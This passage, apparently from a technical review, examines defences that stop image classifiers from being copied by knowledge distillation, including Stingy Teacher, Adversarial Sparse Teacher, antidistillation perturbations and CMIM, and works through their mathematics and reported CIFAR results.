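Another correction assigns the remainder to the true label. A competitor with the training data can use it, but an ordinary API customer can't because it needs labels. If the API hides the remainder, the competitor can choose how much weight to move to the true label. At $T=1$, this amounts to lowering $\lambda$ in the ordinary distillation loss.

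The remaining correction, smoothing, spreads the remainder over the missing tokens. Someone copying a Stingy Teacher can do something similar without knowing the remainder or having any labels, by replacing each minus infinity with an ordinary number such as the lowest kept logit. In the example, the 80 removed classes would then have logits of 4. At $T=20$, the right class gets 1.5% and every other class 1.0%. This is much flatter than the Stingy Teacher's own 7.3% and 4.9%, but the student can match it because it no longer has to keep lowering 80 logits indefinitely. It only has to learn that the right class's logit is 8 higher than the others. Real teachers give the kept classes different logits, and the student learns those differences as well.

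Ma, Huang and colleagues seem to have known that smoothing matters. They compared a "stingy-smooth" teacher with the sparse one on CIFAR-100, and Yilmaz and Keles interpret this work as suggesting that smooth outputs improve distillation.

### What stays hidden

No correction can recover the ratios among the probabilities of the removed classes. If the owner shows only 20 of 100 classes, the copier never learns which of the other 80 the classifier gave higher probabilities. The defence helps against a careful copier only if those ratios are useful for training a student model.

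Wang and Zhou (2025) argue in *TopKD* that most of the useful information is in the teacher's highest logits. In one example, the teacher mistakes a seal in a CIFAR-100 photograph for an otter, but its ten highest classes include several animals that look like a seal. Their method multiplies the top $K$ logits by factors that depend on rank and adds a constant. When the teacher's prediction is wrong, the method raises the true class further. The student then learns to make its logits for each image more similar to the teacher's logits for that image than to those for other images in the batch. A second loss compares the directions of the student's and teacher's logit vectors separately for the highest logits, the most negative ones and the rest.

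With a ResNet-50 teacher on CIFAR-100, a MobileNetV2 student scored 64.60% when trained alone, 67.35% with standard distillation and 72.54% with TopKD. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, TopKD reached 71.52%, below several earlier methods.

These results don't show that a student can do as well with only the top $K$ logits. TopKD uses every logit, and two of the three parts of its second loss cover logits that a Stingy Teacher would mostly remove. It also replaces the KL divergence with other losses, so some of the gain may come from that change rather than from the emphasis on the top logits. A copier could apply the scaling to the kept logits alone, but Wang and Zhou didn't test that.

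Hiding the tail of the teacher's distribution may even help the copier if that tail is noisy. *Distillation Traps and Guards* lists noise in the tail among the causes of failed distillation in language models.

On the other hand, Hinton and colleagues' small network learned to recognise 3s without being shown any. It relied on the small probabilities that its teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. But "3" would often have ranked second or third for a badly written 8 or 5, so a Stingy Teacher that kept the top three of the ten digits would still have shown many of these probabilities.

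## Reshaping the entropy of the outputs

An owner can also return a probability for every class but change how the classifier distributes them. Entropy measures how evenly an output vector spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes have equal probability. With natural logarithms, the four-class cat picture has an entropy of 0.11 at $T=1$, out of a possible 1.39. The table shows three ways to change that output.

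| Output | Cat | Dog | Fox | Truck | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.11 |
| Spread evenly over the wrong classes | 0.850 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.59 |
| Moved to a misleading class | 0.980 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.11 |
| Flattened because it was confident (T = 4) | 0.609 | 0.224 | 0.136 | 0.030 | 1.01 |

Spreading probability evenly over the wrong classes hides the ratios among them. Moving probability to a misleading class replaces the true ratios with false ones. In the table, "dog" and "truck" have swapped values, and the entropy stays the same because it does not depend on which class has which share. Flattening protects nothing by itself, but it makes the wrong-class probabilities large enough for the owner to alter, and the owner can leave doubtful outputs unchanged. Entropy describes one output at a time. CMIM targets a separate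 property, which is how much the outputs vary among pictures of the same class.

### Adversarial images as a source of false peaks

The Adversarial Sparse Teacher (AST), presented in 2024 and published in *IEEE Access* in 2025, moves probability to misleading classes. Yilmaz and Keles took the idea of sparse outputs from the Stingy Teacher but trained the distortion into the classifier. They found misleading classes using adversarial images, which are pictures changed slightly to make a classifier wrong. Such images often fool other networks too, so Yilmaz and Keles expected the outputs to mislead students of many designs.

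The training has four steps:

1. The owner trains an ordinary classifier, the base model.
2. The owner makes an adversarial version of each training image. Starting from a random point near the image, the procedure takes 40 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the base model's loss, and never moves any pixel value by more than 0.3.
3. The owner trains a second network of the same design. For each image, this network also processes the adversarial version, and the owner keeps only its highest few logits. The softened result is the target.
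4. The owner adjusts the network so that its output on the clean image moves towards this target, while a cross-entropy term keeps the true class on top.

If $p$ is the network's output on the clean image and $q$ is the sparse output on the adversarial one, the loss is

$$L_{AST} = wT^2 D(p_T, q_T) + (1-w)\,H(y,p)$$

The weight $w$ is small, but $T^2$ makes up for it. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Yilmaz and Keles used $w=0.03$ and $T=20$, which multiplies the divergence by 12 and the cross-entropy by 0.97. With a ResNet-18 they kept two classes in each target, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 they kept three. (One version of the paper also says that their Stingy Teacher kept 20% of the classes on CIFAR-10 and 10% on CIFAR-100, the reverse of the shares in another version. Two classes out of ten would explain why its CIFAR-10 outputs didn't act like hard labels.)

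A nasty teacher's training only pushes its output away from a normal model's. AST minimizes every term, which gives the output a definite direction.

### A divergence that misses its target

The obvious choice for $D$ would be the KL divergence. Yilmaz and Keles tried it on CIFAR-100 and got a teacher with only 67.25% accuracy, so they replaced it with a function of their own, which they call the exponential predictive divergence:

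$$D(p,q) = \sum_i e^{p_i}(p_i - q_i)$$

A divergence should be lowest when the two vectors agree. This one isn't. Suppose there are two classes and the target is $q=(1,0)$. If the network outputs exactly that, both differences are zero and so is $D$. If it outputs $(0.75, 0.25)$ instead, then

$$D = e^{0.75}(-0.25) + e^{0.25}(0.25) \approx -0.529 + 0.321 = -0.21$$

The wrong answer gives the lower value of $D$, very close to the lowest possible, so a network that minimizes $D$ will stop well short of the target.

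The effect is larger with 100 classes. If the target gives 50% to each of two classes and nothing to the other 98, setting the derivatives equal shows that $D$ is lowest when the two classes get about 27% each and the other 98 share the remaining 46%, just under half a percent apiece. Minimizing KL divergence would instead push those 98 probabilities to zero, as it does with the Stingy Teacher's outputs.

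This calculation puts the network's output in the exponent, as the training loss does, but the paper's definition of the function describes the quantity in the exponent as the target. On that reading, $D$ is linear in the network's output and is lowest when the target's top class gets all the probability. That doesn't reproduce the target either, and it would make the outputs very peaked, whereas the outputs Yilmaz and Keles show have a few peaks over an almost even floor.

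AST's outputs aren't sparse, so it can't work by making clean images look like sparse adversarial ones, although its name and loss roughly suggest that it does. More likely, the training makes the teacher present several other classes as similar to each class, and the student learns these false similarities. Yilmaz and Keles found about six to eight peaks in each CIFAR-100 output, in much the same places for different pictures of one class, with the true class usually the highest.

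One of their tests fits this explanation. When they used the adversarial images without sparsity, keeping all 100 CIFAR-100 classes in the targets, a ResNet-18 student reached 79.05%, slightly more than when trained alone. The reason is probably the temperature. At $T=20$, a full output over 100 classes is nearly flat, with no clear peaks for the student to learn from, but once the owner removes 98 classes, the remaining two get about half the probability each.

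High entropy seems to matter less than Yilmaz and Keles suggest. They list it among the design's aims, but for one CIFAR-100 class they measured an average entropy of 1.998 for the normal classifier, 1.990 for AST and 0.252 for a nasty teacher. These values evidently come from softened outputs and base-10 logarithms, which give a maximum of 2 for 100 classes. AST's outputs were much more spread out than the nasty teacher's, but slightly less spread out than the normal classifier's.

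### What AST did to students

Yilmaz and Keles distilled AST and a nasty teacher into the same students, at the same temperatures, that they had used for the Stingy Teacher. All the students also trained on the true labels, with 90% of the weight on the teacher's outputs.

| Data and teacher | Student | No teacher | Nasty teacher | AST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Five-layer network | 86.64% | 82.98% | 79.82% |
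| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ResNetC-20 | 92.37% | 88.54% | 87.08% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ResNetC-32 | 93.41% | 90.07% | 88.70% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 95.03% | 93.76% | 93.66% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ShuffleNetV2 | 72.10% | 65.01% | 4.37% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 78.28% | 74.68% | 44.01% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | ShuffleNetV2 | 72.10% | 67.14% | 26.32% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 78.28% | 73.87% | 58.63% |
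| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 77.55% | 75.99% | 46.62% |

AST beat the nasty teacher in every row. On CIFAR-10 the margin was at most about 3 points, and for the ResNet-18 student it was a tenth of a point. The large effects are all on CIFAR-100, where the students distilled at $T=20$, the temperature the owner had trained for. The table doesn't include results at other temperatures.

The CIFAR-100 results also depend heavily on the owner's settings. Yilmaz and Keles trained 24 versions of the ResNet-18 teacher with two or three classes kept and different values of $w$ and $T$. The ResNet-18 student's accuracy ranged from 44.01% to 78.84%, and the figure in the table is the lowest. With the other settings unchanged, keeping three classes instead of two raised the student's accuracy from 44.01% to 72.50%, and keeping five raised it to 77.08%. At a slightly higher weight, $w=0.035$,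 keeping two, three and five classes gave 52.46%, 54.96% and 62.32%. Choosing the best version by its students' accuracy makes the defence look stronger than it would be for an owner who has to pick the settings before knowing who will attack.

They also tested copiers with less data. With 50 labelled images per class instead of 500, the CIFAR-100 student reached 54.92% accuracy from a normal teacher, 26.74% from a nasty one and 2.34% from AST. With 250 per class, the figures were 76.79%, 67.42% and 18.20%. These gaps are much wider than with the full data. But there is no figure for a student trained on the same images alone, so it isn't clear how much accuracy the copier would regain by training without the teacher.

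Another experiment trained students on all the images without their labels. On CIFAR-100, the student reached 79.32% with a normal teacher, 73.60% with a nasty one and 28.38% with AST. The AST result is weak evidence of protection against an API customer without labels, because the images were the teacher's own training images. A trained classifier usually gets nearly all of those right, so a customer who kept only the top class for each image would have almost all the true labels, and a ResNet-18 trained on the true labels reached 78.28%. On CIFAR-10, the unlabelled student lost little accuracy even with AST, reaching 92.97% compared with 95.38% with a normal teacher.

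After the nasty teacher but before AST, Wang, Li and Li (2022) proposed the semantic nasty teacher, which also works on the confidence of individual classes, in *Adversarial Training of Anti-Distilled Neural Network with Semantic Regulation of Class Confidence*. As the title indicates, it combines adversarial training with control over the confidence the classifier gives to classes according to their meaning. Ye and colleagues list a 2022 training method by Wang and others, apparently this one, among the defences their tests showed to be distillable.

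### Label smoothing as an accidental defence

Many model owners have used label smoothing, which spreads probability evenly over the wrong classes, without intending it as a defense. A network that fits the smoothed labels perfectly gives "dog", "fox" and "truck" equal probability for every cat picture, so its outputs don't show that cats resemble dogs more than they resemble trucks.

Müller and colleagues found in 2019 that teachers trained with label smoothing produce poor students. Their explanation was that label smoothing pulls the internal representations of each class into a tight cluster. A cat that looks rather like a fox ends up close to every other cat, and the logits no longer reflect the likeness. The teacher can classify correctly without that information, but distillation depends on it.

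Shen, Liu and colleagues argued from experiments with image classifiers and translation models that this view was one-sided in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation?* (2021), though they also described conditions under which smoothing does lose its benefit. A year later, Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues tried to reconcile the two positions in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* and concluded that compatibility depends on the temperature. When a student distils from a smoothed teacher at a high temperature, its internal representations of a class drift towards those of similar classes, which cancels the advantage of the more accurate teacher. They recommend using smoothed teachers at a low temperature.

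If they are right, label smoothing is a weak defence, because the copier chooses the temperature. Ye and colleagues' one successful attack on a smoothed ResNet-50 also suggests this.

### Making room for a perturbation

The remaining approach alters outputs after training. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues changed a language model's next-token probabilities so that its written reasoning became poor training data. A master's thesis completed at the Rochester Institute of Technology in May 2026 adapted this defence to image classifiers. Ullah and Khojasteh describe how the same calculation works for a classifier.

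The owner trains a small network, the proxy, as a stand-in for the copier's unknown student. On some held-out images, the owner measures how far the proxy's outputs are from the teacher's and computes the gradient $g$ of this disagreement with respect to the proxy's weights. Two frozen copies of the proxy have their weights shifted slightly along $g$, one in each direction. For a new image, each class gets a score

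$$\Delta_i = \frac{\log p_i^{+} - \log p_i^{-}}{2\varepsilon}$$

where $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the outputs of the two copies and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the shift. A positive score means that a student who learns to give class $i$ more probability on this image will agree less with the teacher on others. The API adds $s\,\Delta_i$ to the logarithm of each probability, where $s$ is the strength, and then rescales the vector to add up to 1.

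The scores fall mostly on classes to which the teacher assigns low probability. On 98% of CIFAR-100 images, the class with the largest score was outside the teacher's top five. These are the right classes to target for corrupting the ratios that a student learns from, but they usually have almost no probability to alter.

Suppose the owner adds 2.5 to the log-probability of "truck" for the cat picture, which multiplies the probability by about 12 before renormalisation. At $T=4$, this raises "truck" from 3% to 28%, but at $T=1$ it raises it only from 0.0006% to 0.007%, which would hardly affect a student. According to the thesis, this is why the unmodified defence lowered student accuracy by less than 2 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The thesis reports a median combined probability for the wrong classes of 0.20 on CIFAR-100 and 0.09 on CIFAR-10. The teachers that Ullah and Khojasteh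 measured two months later gave the wrong classes far less probability.

The defence in the thesis therefore first flattens the outputs with confidence-based temperature scaling, which gives each image its own temperature. If the top class's probability is below a fixed threshold, the output stays the same. Above the threshold, the softening increases in proportion to the excess. The defence then adds the scores to the wrong classes only, and shuffles the altered probabilities among those classes, with a new shuffle for every query. A value that belonged to "dog" may appear under "truck" in one query and under "fox" in the next.

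Together these steps lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-20 student on CIFAR-100 by about 18 points, a relative drop of 41%, and that of a student on CIFAR-10 by about 27 points. Without the flattening, the scores and the shuffle produced about 63% of the full effect, which fits poorly with the thesis's claim that the defence works for classifiers because of the flattening.

### Flipping the top class on purpose

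Flattening also narrows the gap between the top class and the others. The cat picture's logits for "cat" and "truck" differ by 12 at $T=1$ but only by 3 at $T=4$, so adding more than 3 to the "truck" logit now changes the prediction. The thesis doesn't prevent such flips and treats occasional ones as an advantage, because a copier who falls back on hard labels can't tell which of them to trust. However, customers can't tell which labels to trust either, and the teacher's measured accuracy falls.

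The shuffle works against this purpose. Suppose a flip raises one wrong class to 0.40 and leaves "cat" at 0.35. The shuffle gives the 0.40 to a random wrong class on each query, while "cat" always keeps 0.35, so someone who sends the picture a few times can see which class the classifier originally chose. Ullah and Khojasteh warn more generally that a copier can recover the clean signal by averaging repeated answers when a defence uses fresh randomness each time. Their warning is too strong for a completely random shuffle, because every wrong class would have the same average and the ratios between them would stay hidden. But the copier would still recover the hard label that the flips were meant to spoil.

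Ullah and Khojasteh abandoned most of this design. They found that dividing the logits by $T$ also divides the strength at which each prediction flips by $T$. More softening makes the scores more harmful to the student but makes the teacher correspondingly worse, and no temperature they tried improved this trade-off. They then built a gentler version that lowered only the top logit of overconfident outputs, and compared it with no softening at equal total distortion of the outputs. Over most of the range, the defence without softening harmed the student more, by 1.0 to 3.8 points on CIFAR-100.

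Their replacement, ADS-C, keeps the scores but calculates a separate strength for each image. It uses the largest value, up to a chosen maximum, that still leaves the top class ahead of every other class by 0.05 in log-probability. If the original lead was smaller than that, the output stays unchanged. The top class therefore never changes, and the same image always gets the same output.

| Data | Student from undefended probabilities | Student from ADS-C probabilities | Student from top classes only |
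|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.44% | 51.80% | 81.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.34% | 29.95% | 47.01% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.84% | 34.51% | not given |

The losses are large, but a copier can recover nearly all of them by training on hard labels. On CIFAR-100, training on the undefended probabilities gave only 0.3 points more accuracy than training on the top class alone. A better attacker would have softened the probabilities first, which raised the same student's accuracy by 4.7 points, so the defence might lower such a copier's accuracy by about 5 points, but it can't lower it by 17. The students were also weak to start with, because they trained for 50 epochs without labels or the usual random crops and flips of the images. A ResNet-20 trained on the true labels in Zheng and Yang's experiments reached 69.06%.

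Ullah and Khojasteh again allowed deliberate flips as an option, but fixed them for each image so that repeated queries reveal nothing. When they lifted the limit on a random tenth of CIFAR-100 images, the accuracy of the student trained on top classes fell from 47.0% to 38.5%, and the teacher lost 6.4 points. The thesis was right that flips hurt a copier who relies on hard labels, but the owner's model loses close to one point of accuracy for each point the copier loses, and this ratio gets worse for the owner as the share of images without the limit grows.

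## Making all outputs for a class alike

CMIM, which Ye and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, reduces how much a classifier's outputs for one class differ from each other, whereas the defences described so far change what a copier sees in each output. CMIM trains the classifier to minimize conditional mutual information (CMI), a measure of the variation within each class, together with the usual classification loss.

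### Measuring how much the outputs vary

Yang, Hamidi and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information Constrained Deep Learning for Classification*, introduced CMI as a way to describe classifiers. They wanted to make classifiers more accurate and had no defence in mind. To compute CMI, sort a set of labelled images by true class and average the classifier's output vectors within each class. CMI is the average KL divergence from each image's output to the mean output of its class:

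$$\text{CMI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D(p_j\,\|\,s_{y_j}), \qquad s_y = \frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{j:\,y_j=y} p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the output for image $j$, $y_j$ is its true label, and $n_y$ is the number of images with label $y$. CMI is zero only if all images of a class get the same output vector. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

CMI gets its name from an equivalent definition. Suppose someone knows that a picture shows a cat, but not which cat picture it is. The classifier draws one class at random according to its output probabilities. CMI is the average amount of information the drawn class gives about which picture it was.

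Yang and colleagues measured the CMI of 18 pretrained ImageNet classifiers on the validation images. It ranged from 0.63 nats for EfficientNet-B3 to 1.33 for AlexNet. Within each architecture family, larger networks had lower CMI, with 1.00 for ResNet-18 and 0.75 for ResNet-152, for example. Much of the CMI probably comes from misclassified images. The ResNet-50 they measured gets 24% of these images wrong, and a classifier that always put all its probability on one class, and sent 24% of each class to a single wrong class, would have a CMI of 0.55 nats. CMI also varies widely between classes. *The Interplay of Information Theory and Deep Learning* (Hamidi, 2024) gives 0.927 for goldfish and 0.204 for bee-eaters, a family of birds.

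### Why CMIM covers every temperature

A copier can soften the outputs before training on them, and softening changes the CMI. Suppose a classifier has three classes and two pictures of the first class. The outputs are (0.98, 0.018, 0.002) for one picture and (0.98, 0.002, 0.018) for the other, so the pictures differ only in which wrong class they resemble. The mean output is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and the KL divergence from either output to the mean is

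$$0.018\ln\frac{0.018}{0.01} + 0.002\ln\frac{0.002}{0.01} \approx 0.007$$

The table gives the same calculation after a power transform with power $\alpha = 1/T$.

| α | T | First picture's output | Larger share of the wrong-class probability | CMI in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | (0.9997, 0.0003, 0.000004) | 99% | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.980, 0.018, 0.002) | 90% | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 2 | (0.847, 0.115, 0.038) | 75% | 0.020 |
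| 0.25 | 4 | (0.633, 0.233, 0.134) | 63% | 0.013 |

CMI peaks at an intermediate $\alpha$ because softening moves probability onto the wrong classes, where the two pictures differ, but also evens out the probabilities among those classes. The first effect raises the CMI, and the second lowers it by shrinking the difference between the pictures. In this example, the peak is near $\alpha=0.47$, or a temperature of about 2.1. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, both outputs become uniform and the CMI falls to zero.

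Ye and colleagues found the same shape in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 without any defence. For three randomly chosen classes (beaver, orchids and motorcycle), CMI peaked at $\alpha$ between 0.25 and 0.75, which corresponds to temperatures between 1.3 and 4.

If the owner minimized CMI only at $\alpha=1$, the classifier could get a low value just by becoming more confident. If the wrong-class probabilities in the example were 10,000 times smaller, at 0.0000018 and 0.0000002, the CMI at $\alpha=1$ would fall to less than one millionth of a nat, and the outputs would look practically identical. At $\alpha=0.25$, the CMI would still be 0.002 nats, about 2,700 times as much. A copier who softened the outputs would recover much of the difference between the pictures.

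An earlier experiment by much of the same group suggests that copiers benefit from this. In *Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information*, Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2024) were trying to make better teachers. They argued that CMI measures how much an output shows about a picture beyond its label, such as whether a dog is in a jungle or a desert. For three teacher–student pairs on CIFAR-100, they varied the temperature from 1 to 8 and recorded the teacher's CMI and the student's accuracy. Both were highest at $T=2$ in the pair they discuss most closely, and they report a similar pattern in the other two. They concluded that temperature helps distillation by raising the teacher's CMI. Matching peaks in three pairs are fairly weak evidence of a cause, since the temperature also changes how the student trains.

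CMIM reverses the goal. For each class, Ye and colleagues define the CMI of the power-transformed outputs as

$$\text{CMI}_y(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{j:\,y_j=y} D\bigl(p_j^{(\alpha)}\,\|\,s_y^{(\alpha)}\bigr)$$

where $s_y^{(\alpha)}$ is the mean of the transformed outputs. This isn't the same as transforming the mean. At $\alpha=0.5$ in the example, the mean of the transformed outputs gives each wrong class 0.077, while transforming the original mean would give each of them 0.084.

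### A separate temperature for each class

A copier can use a different temperature for each class, for example softening the teacher's outputs a lot for cat pictures and only slightly for truck pictures. It can pick the temperature by the true label or, without labels, by the teacher's top class. CMIM therefore searches for the worst power separately in each class.

A single shared power could leave some classes almost unprotected. Suppose the classifier also has a low-confidence class, with outputs (0.60, 0.36, 0.04) and (0.60, 0.04, 0.36). The CMI of this class peaks at 0.176 nats near $\alpha=1.6$, where sharpening makes the two outputs more distinct. The worst-case shared power would be close to 1.6, where the confident class has a CMI of only 0.001. Training would then do little to reduce the 0.020 that a copier could reach for the confident class at $\alpha=0.5$. With a separate power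 for each class, the loss includes both peaks.

Giving each class its own power also simplifies the mathematics. The overall CMI is a weighted sum over classes, so the owner can maximize it by choosing the best power for each class separately.

### The objective

The owner wants network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(y,p)\bigr] + \lambda\sum_{y} P(y)\max_{0\le\alpha\le\beta}\text{CMI}_y(\alpha)\Bigr\}$$

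The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy with the true labels. In the second, $P(y)$ is the share of images in class $y$, $\beta$ is the largest power the owner considers, and $\lambda$ sets how much the CMI counts. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the weight in the distillation loss.)

This is a min-max problem. For any given weights, an imagined copier picks the power at which each class's outputs vary most, and the owner looks for weights that minimize this variation.

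The cross-entropy is necessary because a classifier that returned the same vector for every picture would have a CMI of zero. Yang and colleagues tracked a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 during ordinary training. Its CMI began small because the untrained network gave similar outputs for every picture. It rose over the first few epochs as the classes moved apart, then fell as the outputs within each class drew together. CMIM has to let the classes separate while keeping the outputs within each class close together.

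Ye and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and chose the one that gave the lowest CMI without reducing the classifier's accuracy. An owner can do this without knowing anything about the students that copiers will train, unlike the choice of settings for AST. (Another list of settings gives 0.2 and 0.5 for a method with a different abbreviation, apparently an older name for CMIM.)

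### Replacing the maximum with a smooth average

The maximum over $\alpha$ is awkward to train with, because the worst power changes whenever the weights change, and finding it would need a separate search for every class. Ye and colleagues replace it with a log-average-exponential. Their Theorem 1 states that

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le\beta} \text{CMI}_y(\alpha) = \lim_{\omega\to\infty}\frac{1}{\omega}\ln\left[\frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^\beta e^{\omega\,\text{CMI}_y(\alpha)}\,d\alpha\right]$$

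The exponential gives large values far more weight than small ones, and the logarithm then returns the result to the original scale. Increasing $\omega$ gives the largest value even more weight.

The proof traps the right-hand side between two bounds. Call the maximum $M$. The average of $e^{\omega\,\text{CMI}}$ can't be greater than $e^{\omega M}$, so the expression is never above $M$. For the lower bound, take a short interval of length $\varepsilon$ around the power where the maximum occurs, and let $m$ be the smallest CMI in that interval. The interval alone contributes at least $\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}e^{\omega m}$ to the average, so the whole expression is at least

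$$m + \frac{1}{\omega}\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}$$

The second term goes to zero as $\omega$ grows. Shrinking the interval then brings $m$ up to $M$, provided that CMI has no jumps. Ye and colleagues rule out jumps in a separate proof that CMI changes smoothly with $\alpha$. CMI equals the entropy of the class's mean output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs, and they differentiate each part.

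In practice, the owner uses $N$ sampled powers instead of the integral:

$$\frac{1}{\omega}\ln\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\omega\,\text{CMI}_y(\alpha_i)}\right]$$

This can fall below the largest sampled value by as much as $(\ln N)/\omega$. With $N=25$ and $\omega=25$, which Ye and colleagues used in their tests, the gap can be up to 0.13 nats. That is small compared with a CMI of around 1 nat, but larger than the CMI of a class whose outputs are already nearly alike. In the example with two pictures, the values at $\alpha=1$, 0.5 and 0.25 were 0.007, 0.020 and 0.013. At $\omega=25$, the formula gives 0.0139, close to their plain average of 0.0136. It would take $\omega=1{,}000$ to reach 0.019.

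So once the outputs become fairly concentrated, the method minimizes something close to the average CMI over the sampled powers, even though the objective is defined as the worst case. This still helps, because CMI is never negative and the average can be small only if CMI is small at most powers. But it does little extra to reduce a high CMI that occurs over only a narrow range of powers.

### Giving each class its own target vector

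Another obstacle is the mean output $s_y^{(\alpha)}$, which depends on every image in the class and changes whenever the weights change. Ye and colleagues explain that this dependence prevents efficient parallel computation on graphics processors. Small batches are also a problem. They trained on 128 images at a time, which with 100 classes is little more than one image per class. If a batch holds one cat image, the mean of its cat outputs is that image's own output, so the measured CMI is zero however much the outputs vary across cat images.

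They solve this with a device from Yang and colleagues. For each class $y$ and each sampled power $\alpha_i$, they introduce an auxiliary distribution $Q_{y,i}$, which is simply a probability vector that stands in for the mean. Measuring every output against $Q$ instead of the true mean gives

$$\frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{j:\,y_j=y} D\bigl(p_j^{(\alpha_i)}\,\|\,Q_{y,i}\bigr) = \text{CMI}_y(\alpha_i) + D\bigl(s_y^{(\alpha_i)}\,\|\,Q_{y,i}\bigr)$$

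The last term is never negative and is zero only if $Q_{y,i}$ equals the mean. CMI is therefore the smallest value the left side can take over all choices of $Q_{y,i}$. For the two pictures in the example, the mean is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the CMI is 0.0074. If $Q$ is (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) instead, the left side is 0.0102, and the extra 0.0029 is the divergence from the mean to this $Q$ (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding).

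The log-average-exponential rises whenever any of its CMI values rises, so the owner can move the minimization over $Q$ outside it. The min-max problem then becomes a double minimization over the weights and the auxiliary vectors $Q_{y,i}$. If the weights are fixed, the best $Q_{y,i}$ is the mean, which takes one calculation. Fixing the vectors instead gives each picture a definite target for each power, so ordinary gradient descent can train the weights.

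The algorithm alternates between them:

1. At the start of each epoch, draw $N$ powers at random between 0 and $\beta$.
2. Before each training step, take a small sample of training images from every class and run them through the network. Apply each power to the outputs, and average the results within each class to get the new $Q_{y,i}$.
3. Hold these vectors fixed and adjust the weights on the next batch. The gradient lowers the cross-entropy and pulls each transformed output towards its class's vector.
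4. Repeat for all batches, then start the next epoch with new powers.

In the earlier version, which had no power transforms, Yang and colleagues used eight images per class for the averages and updated the vectors slowly to reduce noise. Ye and colleagues point out that the alternation would converge without the randomness from batches and sampling, though perhaps not to the best solution.

The procedure lowers CMI on the owner's training images, but a copier can send other images. In *Differentiable JPEG-Based Input Perturbation for Knowledge Distillation Amplification via Conditional Mutual Information Maximization*, a paper on cooperative distillation, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an input perturbation that raises a teacher's CMI without changing the teacher. CMIM searches for the worst temperature but not the worst inputs.

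### What the settings change

Ye and colleagues trained VGG-16 teachers on CIFAR-100 in three settings and distilled them into ShuffleNetV2 students. The LS student scored 72.65%, with a spread of 0.18 points over three runs.

When varying $\omega$, they used $\beta=2$ and $N=25$. The student's accuracy was 72.65% at $\omega=1$, 72.67% at 2, 72.55% at 5 and 72.52% at 20. Between 20 and 30 it changed by at most 0.01 points. They take the low values at 20 and 30 as a sign that the formula has come close to the true maximum. But the drop from $\omega=1$ to $\omega=20$ is 0.13 points, or 13 of the 10,000 test images, which is less than the spread of the LS student. The results would fit just as well if the formula stayed close to the plain average throughout this range.

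The student ties with the LS student at $\omega=1$ and beats it by two images at $\omega=2$, so whether this teacher counts as undistillable depends on $\omega$.

At $\omega=40$ and above, training failed because the exponentials became too large for the computer to represent. This looks like a limit of the implementation, since programmers usually avoid such overflow by subtracting the largest exponent first and adding it back after the logarithm, which leaves the result unchanged. With that correction, an owner could try values of $\omega$ high enough to approximate the maximum well.

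With $\beta=2$ again and $\omega=25$, the student's accuracy fell steadily as $N$, the number of sampled powers, rose. This is consistent with more powers leaving fewer gaps for a copier to use.

The result for $\beta$ is harder to interpret. With $N=50$ and $\omega=25$, the student's accuracy dropped noticeably once $\beta$ reached 1. Ye and colleagues treat this as a reason for caution and suggest that a large $\beta$ may make training unstable or penalize CMI too heavily. But the owner wants a less accurate student. When $\beta$ is below 1, training covers only softened outputs and never the probabilities that the API actually returns, so the defence may simply protect better when training includes them. Or the teacher itself may have got worse, which student accuracies alone can't rule out. The drop was probably small, since a student still reached 72.53% with $\beta=2$ in the test of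 $\omega$.

### Concentration and confidence

A classifier is concentrated if it gives similar outputs to all pictures of a class, and confident if each output puts nearly all its probability on one class. A classifier that returned (0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025) for every cat would be perfectly concentrated, with a CMI of zero, but only moderately confident. One that gave the two outputs in the worked example would be more confident but less concentrated. CMI doesn't depend on what the shared output is, so it would also be zero if every cat got 0.90 for "cat" and 0.08 for "dog".

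Ye and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about which of these they want. When they introduce CMIM, they describe the ideal as a single vector per class close to a hard label, which would be both concentrated and confident. Later they stress that the clusters don't have to lie near hard labels. Only the cross-entropy term in the objective pulls the outputs towards hard labels, while the CMI term pulls them towards each other.

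They measured the average entropy of a ResNet-50's outputs on the CIFAR-100 test images and found it was 0.064 with ordinary training, 0.102 with CMIM and 0.152 with label smoothing. CMIM therefore made the classifier less confident than ordinary training did, so greater confidence can't explain its lower CMI. Label smoothing raised the entropy further because, unlike CMIM, it explicitly trains the classifier to give every wrong class some probability.

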